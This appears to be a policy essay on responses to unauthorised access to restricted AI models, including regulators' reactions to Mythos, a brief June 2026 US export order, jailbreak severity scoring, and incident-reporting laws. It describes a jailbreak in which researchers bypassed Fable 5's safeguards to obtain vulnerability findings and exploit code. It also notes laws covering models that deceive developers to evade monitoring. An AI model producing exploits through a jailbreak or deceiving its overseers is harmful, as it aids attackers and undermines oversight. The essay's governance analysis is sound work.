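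Statements made after the story broke are easier to misread. On 22 April, the central banks of Australia and New Zealand said they were monitoring Mythos and talking to other regulators. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) puts the Australian bank's comment in a passage about the risks of outside vendors, which makes it look like a response to the access. *Australia and New Zealand central banks monitoring Anthropic's Mythos release* (Qiu and Pal, 2026) links the comment to the model's release. The same article quotes Joachim Nagel, head of Germany's central bank, who had the day before called the model a double-edged sword because it could both improve security systems and help people attack them.

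Australia then went beyond monitoring. Its government was working with Anthropic and other software providers on possible vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Australia working with Anthropic over cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, had published information on advanced AI models on 9 April and added more on 30 April (ASD (2026)). The regulator of banks and insurers said it would act against companies that failed to control AI risks, according to Bloomberg's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026). Its warning followed a late-2025 review that predated Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview.

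In May, ASIC told financial companies to strengthen their defences urgently, warning that "the clock is at a minute to midnight" (Claims Journal, *Australia Regulator Calls for Urgent Cybersecurity Action to Counter Mythos*, 2026).

None of these measures depended on who had used the contractor's login. Banks had good reason to repair their software faster if they expected many attackers to have similar models within a year. The official activity that spring is therefore poor evidence that regulators thought the April access was severe. No central bank or financial regulator appears to have announced a measure in response to the access itself.

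### The US export order of June 2026

The closest example of a full suspension is the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, though it had a different cause. Anthropic released both on 9 June. As with the later 5.1 versions, the two were the same underlying model, but the public one, Fable 5, had stronger safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to them without a licence.

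Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026). One of the legal powers he cited was a rule about goods and technology that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mayer Brown found no precedent for using this rule to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

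Anthropic explained what prompted the order in two posts. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, it wrote that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

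The government has been less specific. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reports. He wouldn't confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand.

Anthropic doesn't mention the April access in either post, and neither does Kessler's reported testimony. Some organisations kept Mythos Preview, the model the April group had used. That would be odd if the April access had prompted the order, so there is no good basis for linking the two.

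#### Who lost access, and for how long

The order applied only to foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available.

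Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that Cisco and the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos kept access to Mythos Preview. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among the organisations that lost access.

On 26 June, Lutnick again allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

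Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. Public accounts don't show how much the filter and the promises each contributed to the decision.

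#### Whether the order was proportionate

Anthropic's tests suggest that the jailbreak gave users very little extra help. All eight other models Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable. If this is right, the order removed little danger, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

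Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government may have had unpublished information. A jailbreak that produces only minor results in one report might lead to more serious ones, and officials may not have wanted to wait while researchers found out. But that is a better reason for a short suspension than for one lasting 18 days, especially if outsiders could repeat the tests on other models within a few days.

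The suspension hurt people the government had no reason to restrict, including American defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also describes damage to US allies' cyber capabilities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that customers had to find every program that called the two models, including tools that switched automatically to Anthropic's latest model. Moving to another model could require new checks on security and customers' data.

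A list of approved users prepared before the incident might have avoided much of this. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended such lists in 2023, so that essential users could keep access to a model when everyone else lost it. Lutnick's letter of 26 June had much the same effect, but it came two weeks late. But such a list isn't always safe. In another of their scenarios, the developer decides not to keep approved users online because attackers could break into those accounts.

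Kessler confirmed that other government departments had not reviewed the order and said that no such review was required. A review might have found a narrower measure, but it would have taken time. One option is to let officials act at once for a few days and require a wider review for anything longer.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the June order, Anthropic proposed a common way to score jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria:

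- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people could obtain the technique.

Developers would use the score to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to damage power grids, Anthropic says it would begin putting defences in place as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

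With some changes, the scale could also help assess unauthorised access. Capability gain is close to uplift. If intruders reach a version with its safeguards off, breadth is high from the start because no tasks are blocked. Discoverability would measure how many other people could get in the same way. A route that needs one particular employee's login would score much lower than a key posted on a public website. But the scale has no criterion for how long the access lasted or whether anyone can end it, so a stolen copy of the weights could score the same as an hour with an unfiltered account.

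### Overreaction and delay

Overreaction does harm beyond the immediate disruption. A developer that expects to lose its main product after every reported weakness has a reason to report fewer. Less cautious competitors may gain its customers. Staff also learn to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms, which can slow the response to a real emergency.

Delay causes harm in other ways. Intruders can save more of the model's answers and pass them on, while old logs disappear. Losses can mount very quickly if the cause is automated. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading company Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault.

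They recommend a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for drastic measures. They also discuss who should have the authority to act. Toyota let any worker on its production line stop it by pulling a cord. A developer could similarly let whoever is on duty cut off a suspicious account, but require a senior manager's approval to suspend the model worldwide. The manager would need a deputy in case nobody can reach them, since an incident may happen outside office hours.

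Shutting down a model causes more disruption when more people rely on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers had built anything on them. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people by the time of the order. Hospitals, power companies and similar customers therefore need a fallback they have already tested, such as an older model or a person who can take over the work.

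Restoring a model needs a separate decision. O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing, ideally by outsiders, before a developer restores a model that could cause a catastrophe. After unauthorised access, those tests should also cover the route used to gain access, because a developer could improve the model's refusals and still leave the contractor's login working.

### What to say before the facts are clear

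An early public statement should separate what the developer has confirmed from what it is still checking. In April, a useful statement might have read: "Outsiders used Mythos Preview through a contractor's account. We ended that access on 21 April. We have not finished searching their prompts, and we will report again by 5 May." The date and the admission about the search are invented, but a statement like this would have given readers much more information than saying only that Anthropic's own systems showed no sign of being affected.

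The developer should delay publishing details that would help other intruders or attackers, such as a way in that it has not yet closed or a software flaw that has not been repaired. It can first share these details privately with the makers of affected software and the operators of essential services. It can still tell the public that it is withholding something and roughly when it expects to publish it.

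First accounts also tend to leave things out. On the day of the June order, Anthropic described a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its 30 June post added the exploit code. Just Security noted that the government had at first published neither the order nor the reason for it. Customers therefore had to rely on the company that was contesting the order. Even a short official summary would have given them something to compare with Anthropic's version.

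### When to reopen the assessment

A developer should decide in advance which findings would change its response. For the April case, these would include:

- evidence that anyone outside the known group used the same route;
- proof that the group used a version without safeguards, or reached other models;
- a gap in the logs that investigators had thought complete;
- an attack that uses a flaw or piece of code found in the group's saved answers;
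- new tests that show the model to be more capable than the assessor assumed.

A disclosure by another company can also prompt a search, as OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test runs. If a developer reports that intruders used one of its contractors, every other developer that shares the contractor has a reason to search its logs again.

Some findings would justify relaxing the response. Investigators might identify everyone in the group, recover their saved answers and find nothing dangerous in them. Software makers might repair the flaws the model found. Or a free model might become equally capable, so continuing to restrict honest users because of the old access would protect almost nobody.

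## When the law requires a report although no harm is known

A developer that finds an intruder in a restricted model can choose to tell the authorities, but three US states and the European Union require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. Whether a developer must report unauthorised access depends on whether the law requires a report for harm, a raised risk of harm, or the security breach itself.

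Suppose someone copies a model's weights on 1 March and the developer notices the same day. On 1 June, police learn that a criminal group plans to attack a hospital with the copy. On 1 September, the attack injures a patient. If only harm triggers the duty to report, the developer has nothing to report until September, and then only if someone traces the injury to the stolen copy. If the breach triggers the duty, the deadline runs from 1 March. If a raised risk triggers it, a developer that considers its model dangerous would report in March, while one that doubts the thief can run the model might wait until June.

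A rule that requires a report when risk has risen therefore leaves much to the judgement of a company that has reasons not to report. The European data-breach test has the same weakness, although a company that doesn't report must be able to show that a risk is unlikely.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They use almost the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident". In the enacted California text, which the legislation archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025), there are four kinds:

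- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

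Only the last is a raised-risk trigger. A developer must therefore report a model that deceives its monitors in this way even if nobody is hurt, but does not have to report the theft of the same model's weights until somebody is hurt.

California's legislature deliberately narrowed the definition. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill passed, lists the changes made to address opponents' concerns. One limited certain kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm". That wording also helps clarify the bill's text, in which the words about injury could be read as applying only to copying weights and not to unauthorised access to them.

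New York also dropped a broader rule. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required developers to report incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The National Law Review lists theft of model weights and unauthorised access to them among the examples. The original list also included unauthorised use of a frontier model, which would cover prompting. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which Hochul signed in March 2026, repealed that version and adopted California's definition.

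The deadlines still differ. California allows 15 days from discovery. In New York, *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief.

The duty's start date is less clear in Illinois, but developers should probably expect to report incidents from 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect that day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the Act's section on incidents has no separate start date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as putting the start of incident reporting on 1 January 2028, but in the Act that date applies to published safety frameworks and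 audits.

### The EU rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An intrusion with none of these results does not meet the definition.

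The Code of Practice for general-purpose models goes further. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, and Anthropic signed it. Under its safety and security chapter, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of model weights (copying them out of the developer's systems), even if no one is injured. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

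The Code can't change the Act, so a developer could argue that the Act still requires a report only when one of the listed harms has occurred. But a signatory that ignored the five-day deadline would find it harder to use the Code as proof of compliance.

| Rule | Does prompt access count? | Is injury required after a theft of weights? | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
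| California SB 53 | Only if a catastrophe follows | Yes, unless a catastrophe follows | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Only if a catastrophe follows | Yes, unless a catastrophe follows | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only if a catastrophe follows | Yes, unless a catastrophe follows | 72 hours | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | Probably 1 January 2027 |
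| EU AI Act | Only if a listed harm follows | Injury or another listed harm | Without undue delay | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Unclear | No | Five days for a serious breach | The same as under the Act | For developers that have signed |

"Catastrophe" in the table means harm that meets the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. All three states also have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

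### The April access under these rules

SB 53 was already in force when the Discord group used Mythos Preview, but on the public facts Anthropic had no duty to report the access to California. The law defines a model weight as a numerical parameter, and the group sent prompts, which return answers computed from those parameters without revealing them. A lawyer might argue that using a model is a form of access to its weights, but that still would not create a duty to report because nobody is known to have been hurt. The result would be the same in New York and Illinois.

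Cal OES, which receives reports under California's SB 53, published a bulletin about Mythos that described Anthropic's response. The bulletin doesn't show that Anthropic filed a report under that law. Such reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders would not normally see one.

On the public facts, the EU Act does not require a report either. Whether the Code does is unclear. An outsider's use of a contractor's access is a security breach in the ordinary sense, but the Commission could reasonably disagree with Anthropic about whether it was serious. The EU rules also depend on whether Anthropic had placed the model on the European market, and giving access to a few selected organisations is a borderline case. If the Code's deadline did apply and Anthropic learned of the access on 21 April, its first report was due by 26 April.

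New York's repealed version comes closest to covering the case. The group's use was unauthorised, so the dispute would have been over whether it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. One could fairly argue that it did, because the group had access for two weeks to a model that its developer considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic could have replied that the only known users were building websites.

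### A theft of weights with no known misuse

If someone copied the weights of Mythos Preview and nobody could find any misuse, the three state laws would not require a report, but the Code would require one within five days. The repealed version of New York's law would probably have required one too, because a thief can run a capable model without safeguards for as long as they like.

Read literally, even the states' 24-hour rule might not require a report before anyone is hurt. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft of weights becomes such an incident only once it has injured someone. If a thief announced an attack on a hospital for the next day, the developer would have strong reason to call the police, but it is doubtful that these laws would require it to. A court might read the rule more broadly, because the literal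 reading defeats much of its purpose.

After an injury, the duty to report could also arise late, because the developer would usually depend on the victim's investigators to trace the injury to the stolen copy of the model.

The state laws also put the duty on whoever trained the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host or use other developers' models are not frontier developers. If a thief takes a model from a cloud host, the host may have to warn its customer under their contract, but only the developer would have to report to the state under these laws.

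Two other provisions can apply before anyone is hurt. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company's framework promises to tell the government about any theft of weights, the company is legally bound to do so. The state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer can stay silent about an intrusion, but it could break the law by claiming to have ruled out catastrophic misuse without ever searching the logs.

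### What the catastrophe threshold leaves out

All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control.

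This leaves out much of the harm that could plausibly follow from the April access. The reasonable worst case is ransom attacks on dozens of small organisations, which would cause losses far below $1 billion and probably fewer than 50 deaths. Even an attack that killed 60 people might not count if criminals directed it themselves and used the model only to write the exploit. A single death would not count under the rule for weights either, because the group had only prompt access. Under the EU Act, one death could count if the model indirectly led to it.

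The threshold also applies to damage from a "single incident". If criminals carried out 200 separate attacks costing $6 million each, the damage would total $1.2 billion, but each attack would be far below the threshold. A single worm that caused the same damage could exceed it if it spread without meaningful human oversight.

The state laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of AI models that includes chatbots). This exclusion resembles an uplift test but uses a different baseline. An assessor measuring uplift would count a free open-weight model among the intruder's alternatives, whereas under the statutes a developer can't use that model's answers to show that the information was already public.

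A high threshold makes sense for deciding which dangers a safety framework must address, since a company can't plan in detail for every crime. It is less suitable for incident reports, because an authority that is notified only after a catastrophe will learn of it at about the same time as the public.

### Federal law up to December 2026

No federal law appears to have overridden the state rules by early December 2026. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 can't repeal state laws, but it directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

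In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill in Congress that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. It used the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They later split the draft into separate bills. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, covers catastrophic risk and would require incident reports to the federal government and replace the three states' frontier safety laws, according to Trahan's office, cited in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

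The plan changed after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill, possibly without Obernolte. The new version would override only less stringent state laws and expand incident reporting. They don't say whether the expansion would cover breaches without harm.

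Each state law lets a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own, if the state has designated the federal standard as at least roughly as strict.

### Should developers have to report breaches without harm?

One argument for such a duty is that it would serve the stated purpose of the existing laws. SB 53's findings describe incident reports as a way to keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A theft of weights is an emerging risk as soon as it happens. An early report would let officials warn likely targets and speed up software repairs while these steps could still prevent an attack.

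Other developers could also learn from such a report, especially those that share a contractor with the victim. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and mistakes from pilots and others since 1976, and the US regulator generally doesn't penalise people who promptly report unintentional violations. The comparison has limits, because thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, while only a few companies train frontier models and their security failures may have little in common.

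Thefts of a frontier model's weights seem to be very rare, so a duty to report them is unlikely to overwhelm officials. Filing a report also takes little work, at least in Illinois, where the law asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short plain description, and lets the developer correct the report later. A duty to report every unauthorised prompt, however, would be unworkable. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and a separate report on each would have made any serious case hard to find.

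A report may also expose a weakness before the developer has fixed it. All three states exempt incident reports from public records laws, but officials may pass them to other parts of government, and each extra copy could be stolen. Anonymous annual summaries offer limited protection because there are so few developers that readers might easily guess which one had lost control of a restricted model. As with public statements, the developer could supply the technical details after fixing the weakness.

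Developers may avoid looking for incidents they would have to report. A rule that applies only once an incident is discovered makes this worse, because a company that doesn't search its logs is unlikely to discover one. Regulators could require a search after any credible tip and treat a prompt report as a reason for leniency.

On balance, the case for requiring a report after any breach is strong when model weights are stolen, because the theft can't be undone and there would be few reports. When outsiders can only send prompts to a model, the rule should be narrower, perhaps covering only restricted models that they reached with safeguards off or used for more than a day. The second condition would have required Anthropic to report the April access without anyone first deciding whether the group meant harm.
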